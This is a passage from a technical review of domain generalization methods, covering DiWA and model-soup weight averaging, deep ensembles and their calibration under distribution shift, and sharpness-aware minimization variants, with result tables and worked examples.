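Ramé and colleagues developed DiWA at about the same time as model soups and tested it on DomainBed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Attach a new classifier to the pretrained network and use the same starting weights for every run.
2. Fine-tune 20 models, drawing the hyperparameters for each at random from narrow ranges.
3. From each run, take the checkpoint with the best accuracy on validation data from the training domains.
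4. Average all 20 models, or choose among them with the greedy rule.

The starting classifier can be random or come from linear probing, which trains the classifier alone while the rest of the network stays fixed. A random classifier may distort the pretrained features early in fine-tuning. Linear probing reduces this risk and keeps the models closer together. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy on the five datasets.

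| Method | Random classifier start (%) | Linear-probe start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, best of 20 runs | 64.6 | 65.6 |
| Simple moving average, best of 20 runs | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| DiWA, greedy | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| DiWA, 60 runs | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The best result, 68.0%, is 1.1 points above SWAD's 66.9%, but not all of that gain comes from combining separate runs. SWAD started from a random classifier, and DiWA's average of 20 models scored 66.8% with the same kind of start. Linear probing by itself added a point to ERM and half a point to the simple moving average. Averaging 20 runs beat the moving average with the same start by 0.2 points in one column and 0.5 in the other. The 60-run version has another advantage because its models come from three different splits of the data, so together they trained on images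 that any one split sets aside for validation.

Averaging models from separate runs works better than averaging checkpoints from a single run when the number of models is large. On Office-Home, Ramé and colleagues averaged up to 60 checkpoints from one good run and up to 60 models from different runs. Accuracy improved in both cases as they added models, but it gradually became higher for the average over different runs. Most of the benefit on DomainBed still came from the first few models. With a linear-probe start, averaging five runs reached 67.1%, averaging 20 reached 67.6% and averaging 60 reached 68.0%.

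Greedy selection helps most when some runs perform badly. With a random start on Terra Incognita, the uniform average scored 48.9% and the greedy average 50.5%. Neither kind of selection improves accuracy on every domain. On LabelMe, the photo collection in VLCS where SWAD also lost accuracy, the 60-run average scored 62.4%, two points below ERM with the same start.

Different training objectives can add further variety. On the art domain of Office-Home, averaging the weights of 20 ERM models gave a score of 67.3%. Mixing in models trained with CORAL and with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised this to 68.4%. The gain is small and limited to one domain, but it suggests that models can stay connected even when they minimize different losses.

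### When averaging fails

Ramé and colleagues also used the art domain to test the effect of making the runs less similar. They trained models on clip art, product shots and photographs, then compared averaging the models' weights with ensembling the models.

| Setting | Average of 20 (%) | Ensemble of 20 (%) | Average of 60 (%) | Ensemble of 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting classifier, mild hyperparameters | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
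| Different starting classifiers, mild hyperparameters | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Same starting classifier, extreme hyperparameters | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

Different starting classifiers improved the ensemble but made the weight average worse. The rest of the network still started from the same weights, so the difference in the final layer alone lowered the weight average's score by 2.3 points. The weight average still scored above ERM's 62.9% on this domain.

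Extreme hyperparameters did much more damage. The mild learning rates were 1, 3 and 5 times $10^{-5}$, while the extreme ones ranged more than thirtyfold, from $10^{-5}$ to about $3\times10^{-4}$. Batch size, which was fixed at 32 in the mild setting, also varied. The ensemble did worse too, because some of its members were poor, but the weight average scored nearly eight points below it. The extreme ranges are DomainBed's defaults, so anyone who averages all the models from a standard DomainBed search has reason to expect a bad model.

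When weight averaging fails, high learning rates are the most likely cause. When Ramé and colleagues paired models with increasingly different learning rates, the pairs made more varied predictions, but the weight average fell further behind the ensemble. In the soups experiments, Wortsman and colleagues also found error barriers mainly between models trained with high learning rates. Those models were also less accurate, so the greedy rule usually left them out. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that even when fine-tuned models differed in only one hyperparameter, averaging them improved some soups considerably but made others less accurate.

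Starting from the same pretrained weights seems to be the firmest requirement for averaging. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averages of separately pretrained language models score near random on benchmarks, while averages of models from continued pretraining slightly beat ensembles.

### Weight averages compared with ensembles

There is a simple reason why the two kinds of average often give similar predictions. Let $\bar\theta$ be the mean of the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. If each model is close to the mean, its output is approximately

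$$f(x;\theta_m) \approx f(x;\bar\theta) + \nabla f(x;\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_m-\bar\theta).$$

Averaging this over all the models removes the last term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and leaves $f(x;\bar\theta)$, the output of the weight average. The approximation error grows with the square of the models' distance from their mean, so if that distance doubles, the weight average can differ from the ensemble about four times as much. Ramé and colleagues base their analysis of DiWA's error on this similarity between the weight average and the ensemble.

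The approximation does not determine which of the two will be more accurate. For a soup of two models, Wortsman and colleagues estimated the difference in loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}} \approx \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}_{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2} + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_Y[\Delta f_Y(x)]\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models. If the loss dips between them, the curvature is positive and favors the soup. The second term favors the ensemble and depends on $\Delta f_Y$, the gap between the two models' scores for class $Y$, where $Y$ is drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities. This term is small when the models agree or when the soup is confident in one class. The constant $\beta$ rescales the scores so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.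 When Wortsman and colleagues left out the highest learning rate, the estimate correlated strongly with the true difference on real pairs of models.

In their experiments, ensembles tended to be more accurate on ImageNet and soups more accurate under shift. The greedy ensemble of the small CLIP models was 0.9 points ahead of the greedy soup on ImageNet and 1.3 behind on the shifted sets. For ViT-G, the two tied on ImageNet and the soup was 0.7 points ahead under shift. The soups' advantage under shift is a little surprising, since models are usually less confident on unfamiliar images, which should favor the ensemble. If the formula holds under shift, the loss must curve more sharply between the models there. Ramé and colleagues point to the same formula to explain why averages beat ensembles on the art domain, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

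The comparison also depends on which models the ensemble may include. In the art experiment, an ensemble of 60 models with different starting classifiers scored highest, at 68.5%, while the best weight average scored 67.7%. Models that are safe to average are less varied, so comparing the two methods on the same models understates what an ensemble can do. Ensembles also usually improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but soups did not improve it substantially.

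### Angles between models

Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between two models' updates, $\theta_1-\theta_0$ and $\theta_2-\theta_0$, and found that pairs at wider angles gained more from averaging. Changing the seed, learning rate or augmentation could widen the angle. *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2023), a master's thesis posted online in 2025, adds a penalty during training when two models have similar gradients, so that they move apart, and then averages them. The correlation in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments doesn't guarantee that this will help, because the wide angles there came from changes in training that may have affected the results in other ways.

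Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Model soups need only one ingredient*. They merged all 2,415 pairs of 70 CLIP models from the soups experiment and found that accuracy improved on both ImageNet and the shifted sets mainly when the angle between the two models' updates was small. Many other pairs got worse on both.

The two findings use different baselines. Wortsman and colleagues compared each average with the mean accuracy of the pair, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better model. If two models score 80% and 72% and their average scores 78%, the average gains two points by the first measure and loses two by the second. The newer experiment also used a merging rule, Model Stock, that depends on the angle, and its detailed plots of alignment show only one good pair and one bad pair. Better support comes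 from a variant of the greedy soup that selects models by alignment instead of validation accuracy and performs about as well. The results fit the pattern on Office-Home, where variety helped as long as the models could still be averaged successfully.

Averaging models at a wide angle also moves the result back toward the pretrained weights, which may be another reason for the gains there. If two updates have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\varphi$, the averaged model lies $r\cos(\varphi/2)$ from the pretrained weights, which is $0.87r$ at 60 degrees and $0.71r$ at 90 degrees. WiSE-FT deliberately moves a fine-tuned model toward the pretrained one, and for CLIP this improves accuracy under distribution shift, so some of a soup's robustness may come from the same effect.

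### Soups with fewer models

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, make use of that pull to get by with two fine-tuned models. They found that accuracy was closely linked to how near a model lies to the center of the fine-tuned weights, and they estimate that center from two models and the pretrained network. In each layer, the method averages the two updates and multiplies the result by

$$\lambda = \frac{2\cos\varphi}{1+\cos\varphi}.$$

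If the updates are identical, $\lambda=1$ and the average is unchanged. When the angle between them is 60 degrees, $\lambda$ is two thirds, and at 90 degrees it is zero, which restores the pretrained layer.

*Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) compared this rule with a plain average and with its own search method. The search moves the two models and their averages toward or away from the pretrained weights and keeps whatever improves validation accuracy. All the methods started from the same small CLIP models. The last column gives the average over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

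| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of three shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better of the two fine-tuned models | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain average of the two | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 48.9 |
| Search with ImageNet validation | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search with sketch validation | 77.2 | 51.9 |

A plain average of two models recovered only about a third of the robustness that fine-tuning had removed. Model Stock recovered all of it and a little more. The search did even better with labeled sketches, and the gain carried over to ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. But domain generalization doesn't allow labeled images from a shifted test set. With ImageNet validation alone, the search was worse than Model Stock on every test. Buades and Lisani didn't compare their search with WiSE-FT, the obvious comparison for a method that moves along lines to the pretrained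 weights.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues go further and edit a single fine-tuned model. Their method, MonoSoup, uses a singular value decomposition to split each layer's update into its strong and weak directions, then rescales the two parts without using any data. Applied to the CLIP model with the best ImageNet accuracy, it raised accuracy under shift from 48.0% to 48.9%, or to 50.0% in a version with a hand-set threshold. The greedy soup reached 50.7% and was also better on ImageNet. MonoSoup beat the greedy soup under shift, with 50.9%, when applied to the most robust of the 70 checkpoints, but finding that checkpoint requires shifted test data. The largest gains were on weak models, with the least robust one rising from 36.7% to 42.8%. The evidence supports using MonoSoup to improve a single available checkpoint more than it supports the claim in the paper's title.

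*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) trains several adapters, small modules added to a fixed network, and joins their hidden units into one wider adapter. The wider adapter's output is exactly the mean of the separate outputs, so it is an ensemble in a single module and doesn't need linear connectivity. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, observe that a soup can be computed by gradient descent, with each step moving toward one of the models. They replace plain gradient descent with optimizers such as Adam and report better accuracy than ordinary soups, especially out of distribution. Unlike a plain mean, their method requires choosing an optimizer, a learning rate and a number of passes.

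*High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), the newest challenge to DiWA on DomainBed, uses only one training run. At each training step, it resets a new random 80% of a ResNet's convolution filters to their pretrained values, or 90% of the weights in the corresponding layers of a vision transformer. It reports accuracy comparable to that of DiWA and of ensembles, each with 18 models, on the five datasets. The method resembles an ensemble because it trains many overlapping partial networks, but it also keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. Its success is therefore compatible with either account of why soups work, though it weakens the case that robust accuracy on DomainBed requires many separate runs.

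## Ensembles under distribution shift: accuracy, calibration and uncertainty

Unlike models used for weight averaging, the members of an ensemble don't have to be close together in weight space, so they can start from different random weights or even have different architectures. Running several models also shows how much their predictions for an input differ, which a single averaged model can't do.

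### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several copies of a network separately on the whole training set, each with random starting weights and a random data order, and average the class probabilities. Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and resampling made the ensemble worse in the paper's experiments.

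Most of the gain comes from the first few members. On ImageNet, one network had an error rate of 22.2%, two had 20.5%, five had 19.1% and ten had 18.7%. Going from five members to ten doubled the storage and the compute for training and running the ensemble, but lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues focused more on uncertainty than on accuracy. They trained an ensemble of networks on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. A network trained this way can only classify a letter as a digit, so the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the ten digits. The ensemble's predictions on letters became more even as they added networks. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random units switched off and averages the results, remained confident about some letters.

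All members of an ensemble on DomainBed start from the same pretrained network, so their predictions probably disagree less than those of networks trained from scratch.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it picks. The classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its number of predictions $n_b$:

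$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 48 right, which is 80%. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, or 65%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A classifier that ignores the image and always predicts the overall class frequencies has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. It penalizes both poor calibration and uninformative predictions.

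Averaging predictions lowers confidence when the members favor different classes. If one network gives "horse" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.55 and 0.45. The ensemble's confidence is 0.55, while the mean confidence of its members is 0.85. If both networks had favored "horse", the ensemble's confidence would have equaled that mean. An ensemble can therefore never be more confident than its members are on average. This usually helps calibration, because modern networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

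### Calibration as the shift grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven methods on images, newsgroup posts, ad clicks and bacterial DNA. For the main image experiments, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them on corrupted copies of the test images, using 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten members. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted test sets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of these test sets exceeded.

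| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's class scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which class ranks first. The experimenter picks the constant using validation data from the training distribution. The method works well on that distribution, but the constant chosen for clean images was too small for heavily corrupted ones.

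Ensembles were also the most accurate method on corrupted images. Five members gave most of the benefit, although accuracy and calibration kept improving slightly up to 50. Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption increased, but ensembles lost calibration more slowly than the others.

Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over the weights did better than ensembles, though Ovadia and colleagues had trouble getting it to work on larger problems. On the ad-click data, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once they randomized more than 60% of the categorical values.

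### When averaging makes calibration worse

Lower confidence improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. Suppose two networks on a two-class problem each have a confidence of 0.8 on every input and an accuracy of 80%, so both are perfectly calibrated. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of inputs and are right on 94% of those, but the ensemble's confidence there is still 0.8. On the other 32% they disagree, and the ensemble assigns each class a probability of 0.5. The ensemble's ECE is therefore about 0.10, compared with zero for each network.

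Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derived this effect for two-class problems in general. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of the first class, and let $y$ be 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise. They define

$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\big],$$

which is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an equal average of two models,

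$$D\Big(\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big) = \frac{D(p_1)+D(p_2)}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big].$$

The last term grows with the difference between the models. In the example above, it lowers $D$ from zero to −0.058. The diversity that makes an ensemble more accurate therefore also pushes it toward underconfidence.

The problem is common in practice because some training methods, such as Mixup, which blends images and their labels, already make networks less confident. When Rahaman and Thiery used Mixup on CIFAR-100, averaging dropout predictions raised the ECE from 4.9% for single models to 9.1%. Averaging predictions with SWAG, which draws networks from a distribution fitted to the weights of a training run, raised it from 3.3% to 5.5%.

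Their remedy, averaging first and then applying temperature scaling to the result, halved the ECE of ordinary ensembles on several small training sets. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reached the same conclusion from theory and from tests on CIFAR-100, where averaging calibrated networks gave an underconfident ensemble. Both results concern test images from the training distribution, and the best order of averaging and scaling is different under shift.

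### Natural shifts and fine-tuned models

Image corruptions such as blur and fog are poor substitutes for natural shifts such as a new hospital or a new drawing style. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. The tasks included tissue slides with different stains, mammograms from different scanners, wildlife cameras in new places, and DomainNet with photographs as the only training domain. Some models started from random weights and others from foundation models such as CLIP, which are large networks pretrained on broad data.

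The fine-tuned foundation models were much better calibrated under shift, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied afterwards. A further test suggested that the cause was pretraining, not model size. For both kinds of initialization, ensembles of three randomly chosen models were better calibrated than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results.

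Applying temperature scaling to the ensemble's output gave better in-domain calibration on five of the eight datasets, while scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on the shifted test sets. Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident in-domain, which probably helps under shift because it partly cancels the overconfidence that networks develop there. If so, the best amount of underconfidence depends on the shift, which nobody can measure in advance.

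Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for calibration. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones was usually enough to improve the calibration of single models under shift. It often made the calibration of ensembles worse, perhaps because their confidence was already low enough.

The results are compatible with those of Rahaman and Thiery, whose ensembles did worse when the members were already calibrated or underconfident. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty, but adds that their advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated.

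### Could one larger model do the same?

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that an ensemble beats its own members. They doubt that it does anything under shift that a larger single network of equal in-domain accuracy would not do. Their first argument concerns disagreement. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by $U(p) = 1-\sum_c p_c^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$,

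$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + \sum_c \mathrm{Var}_m\big(p_{m,c}\big).$$

The first term is the average uncertainty of the members, and the second is their disagreement. For the two networks that disagreed on horse versus dog, the terms are 0.25 and 0.245, which add up to the ensemble's total uncertainty of 0.495.

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among ensemble members gives little warning of distribution shift beyond the members' individual uncertainty. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on shifted images overall, but among images on which they were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary images. The overall rise came from each member becoming less certain, which can also be measured with a single network.

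They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network that had about the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wide network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as between two ensembles of equal accuracy.

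When many networks' accuracy on a shifted test set is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary images, the points lie close to a line. A method is called effectively robust if it lands above the line, doing better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts. Abe and colleagues drew the line with 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and their ensembles fell on it, including those that mixed architectures. The ensembles also showed no extra robustness in Brier score or a measure of calibration.

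Ovadia and colleagues had already tested networks with twice as many filters per layer on CIFAR-10, and under medium and heavy corruption these were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the ordinary ones. Extra capacity is evidently not enough by itself. This doesn't contradict Abe and colleagues, whose claim is about single networks that match an ensemble's in-domain performance, and who concede that such a network isn't always easy to train. Ensembles therefore remain the more dependable way to get the improvement.

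In *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020) searched automatically for sets of different architectures that work well together. Their ensembles beat ordinary deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift, sometimes even though their members were weaker on average. In one comparison, they beat an ordinary ensemble that used the best of 15,625 possible architectures. These results show that variety has value, but they don't refute Abe and colleagues, because an ensemble that is better on ordinary images should also be better on shifted ones.

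A more serious difficulty comes from WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned CLIP model with the original. The version that changes only the final layer is also an ensemble, and it was 1.5 points less accurate than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet but 3.3 points more accurate under shift. A line on which the two accuracies rise together cannot explain this result. Abe and colleagues' conclusion may hold only for ensembles whose members share their training data, as theirs did and as is usual on DomainBed. CLIP had also been trained on a large collection of web images.

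Researchers also disagree about how ensembles relate to Bayesian averaging, which weights every possible model by its probability given the data. Many regard an ensemble as an approximation to it. Abe and colleagues object that true Bayesian averaging would show more disagreement on shifted inputs at any given level of member uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles perform the averaging exactly if one also learns the prior from the data. This reinterpretation does not affect the measured results.

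### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

In domain generalization, every test image belongs to a known class. A deployed classifier also receives images from unknown classes, which it should flag instead of guessing. Ensembles remain strong at this task. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation because it uses only one trained model. In the paper's test of detecting photographs of house numbers, this method scored 0.885, while an ensemble method scored 0.943 with five members and 0.953 with ten. Having several members does not guarantee a better score, since a Bayesian method with five members scored 0.843.

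Weight averages could replace ensembles and use less compute if they worked as well. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a version that learns how much each saved checkpoint should count. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and used low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar image. The table gives the percent chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, which would be 50 with guessing.

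| Method | House numbers | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 |
| Learned weight average | 78.7 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Learned average with correction | 79.0 | 74.3 | 75.2 |

The plain average helped on one test set and hurt on the other two. The correction lets training adjust the strongest direction in the final layer's weights separately from the rest, because this direction is thought to cause much of the overconfidence. The correction improved all three scores. But the ranking changed with a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. With that detector, the plain average scored 84.1 on house numbers and the corrected one scored 66.3. The value of weight averaging for detection depends heavily on the detector, at least on this dataset. The experiment did not include equal-weight averages such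 as SWAD.

### Ensembles of averages on DomainBed

The members of an ensemble can be averaged models. Arpit and colleagues built such an ensemble with their simple moving average (SMA) and called it an ensemble of averages. They ran training six times with different seeds, hyperparameters and data splits, then combined the outputs of the six averaged models.

They average the class scores before converting them to probabilities, which differs slightly from the usual deep ensemble. For two classes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Networks that give "horse" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have odds of 9 and 0.25, whose geometric mean is 1.5, so the ensemble gives "horse" 0.6 instead of the 0.55 it would get from averaging the probabilities.

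The table shows out-of-domain accuracy in percent with a ResNet-50.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.4 | 77.1 | 66.6 | 48.3 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| SMA | 87.5 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
| Ordinary ensemble of six | 87.6 | 78.5 | 70.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 66.8 |
| Ensemble of six averages | 88.6 | 79.1 | 72.5 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 68.0 |

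A single moving average improved on ERM by 2.5 points and an ordinary ensemble of six models by 2.8, though the ensemble takes six times as much compute to run. Combining the two methods gave the best score on every dataset except DomainNet, where the ordinary ensemble was slightly ahead. The combination improved on ERM by 4.0 points, less than the 5.3 points their separate gains add up to. The two methods seem to remove some of the same errors, as one would expect if both work mainly by reducing variance.

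The comparison is slightly biased toward the ensembles because, as with DiWA's 60 runs, the members together have trained on images that any single run sets aside for validation. The ensemble scores also have no error bars, because each ensemble uses all the available runs. Still, the moving average improved ensembles of every size that Arpit and colleagues tried, so the 1.2-point gain over the ordinary ensemble is unlikely to be due to chance.

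DiWA also reached 68.0%, but it needed all 60 runs and a classifier trained in advance. It produces a single model to run, so the better choice depends on whether training or running the model takes more compute. Neither result shows whether an ensemble is necessary. Six ResNet-50s have about 150 million weights together, so a fair test of Abe and colleagues' argument on DomainBed would need a single network of that size, pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs.

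## Optimizers that search for flat minima

Any flat regions that weight averaging finds are a by-product, whereas sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and its successors search for them throughout training. At every step, they estimate how much the loss could rise near the current weights. SAM gained little over ERM on DomainBed, but several variants designed for domain generalization have larger reported gains, and one has slightly higher reported accuracy than SWAD.

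### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, designed SAM for ordinary image classification. It replaces the training loss $L(\theta)$ with the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

This is the robust loss of Cha and colleagues, with $\rho$ in place of $\gamma$. It equals the ordinary loss plus the largest possible increase in loss within the neighborhood, so minimizing it favors weights where both are small. Foret and colleagues motivate the objective by proving that, with high probability, the loss on new data from the training distribution is at most the worst training loss in the neighborhood plus a term that grows with $\|\theta\|^2/\rho^2$. This bound does not apply to unseen domains.

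Finding the true worst point in a space of millions of weights would take far too long. SAM relies on the fact that over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, $L(\theta+\epsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\epsilon^\top\nabla L(\theta)$. A linear function rises fastest along its gradient, so the worst perturbation of length $\rho$ is approximately

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}.$$

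SAM then computes a second gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat\epsilon).$$

The exact derivative of the objective has another term, because $\hat\epsilon$ also changes with $\theta$. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time. Their one experiment that kept it gave worse results, which surprised them.

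As an example, we use the loss $L(u,v)=\tfrac12(u^2+10v^2)$, which is ten times as curved in $v$ as in $u$. We start at $(3, 0.4)$ with $\rho=0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.05.

1. The gradient is $(u, 10v) = (3, 4)$, which has length 5.
2. The perturbation is $0.5\times(3,4)/5=(0.3, 0.4)$, so SAM moves uphill to $(3.3, 0.8)$. The loss there is 8.65, compared with 5.30 at the start. The true maximum within the circle is about 8.81, so the linear shortcut finds most of the rise.
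3. The gradient at the perturbed point is $(3.3, 8)$.
4. SAM goes back to $(3, 0.4)$ and subtracts 0.05 times this gradient, which gives $(2.835, 0)$.

An ordinary gradient step would have ended at $(2.85, 0.2)$. The two methods move almost equally far in the flat direction, but SAM moves twice as far in the steep one. In general, the second gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L(\theta)+\rho\,\frac{H\,\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|},$$

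where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The added term is $\rho$ times the gradient of $\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM behaves roughly as if it also penalized steep slopes.

SAM can also leave a narrow valley. Ordinary gradient steps shrink near a minimum because the slope does, but SAM's uphill move always has length $\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM just beside the minimum uses the slope about 0.1 away from it. That slope is 0.2 on the flat curve $w^2$ and 20 on the sharp curve $100w^2$. SAM's steps are therefore a hundred times larger in the sharp valley, which makes it hard for the weights to settle there.

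Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, turn this into a bound. Under simplifying assumptions, SAM can remain at a minimum only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian satisfies

$$\lambda_{\max}\le\sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\,\eta^2}},$$

where $b$ is the batch size and $\Gamma$ is a bound on the gradient's length. With the other quantities fixed, doubling $\rho$ lowers the limit by 21%, while doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. Deng and Pang trained 900 models on CIFAR-100, and a larger $\rho$ did go with a smaller largest eigenvalue. But test accuracy could fall when the radius became too large, so the flattest models were not always the most accurate.

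SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Foret and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and used the better of its scores from the standard and doubled lengths. SAM still performed better, for example cutting the error rate of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%.

SAM helped much less on unseen domains. On DomainBed, it gained only 0.3 points over Cha and colleagues' rerun of ERM, while SWAD gained 2.7 points and increased training time far less.

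### Variants for domain generalization

Later methods keep the idea of SAM but change how it measures sharpness or computes the perturbation. Sharpness-aware gradient matching (SAGM), introduced in 2023, addresses a weakness in the objective itself. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.30 that rises to 0.50 nearby, and another has a loss of 0.45 that also rises to 0.50. SAM's objective gives them the same score, although the first fits the data better and the second is flatter. SAGM tries to lower the ordinary loss $L$ and the perturbed loss $L_p(\theta)=L(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$ together. Gupta, Jangid and colleagues (2025), in *FedTAIL*, write its objective as

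$$L(\theta)+L_p(\theta)-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla L(\theta),\nabla L_p(\theta)\big\rangle.$$

The last term rewards weights where the two gradients point the same way. For a small $\alpha$, the last two terms together are close to $L_p(\theta-\alpha\nabla L(\theta))$, the perturbed loss after one ordinary descent step. SAGM therefore favors weights where a descent step on the ordinary loss also reduces the perturbed loss. In the worked example, the gradients $(3,4)$ and $(3.3,8)$ have a cosine of 0.97, so they are already nearly aligned. But both come from the pooled data, so aligning them does not align the gradients of different training domains.

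Flatness-aware minimization for domain generalization (FAD) combines two definitions of flatness. Zeroth-order flatness, which SAM uses, is the largest rise in loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights. First-order flatness depends on the steepest slope within that distance. For example, the loss $0.01\sin(100w)$ never varies by more than 0.02, so it looks flat by the zeroth-order definition, but its slope reaches 1.

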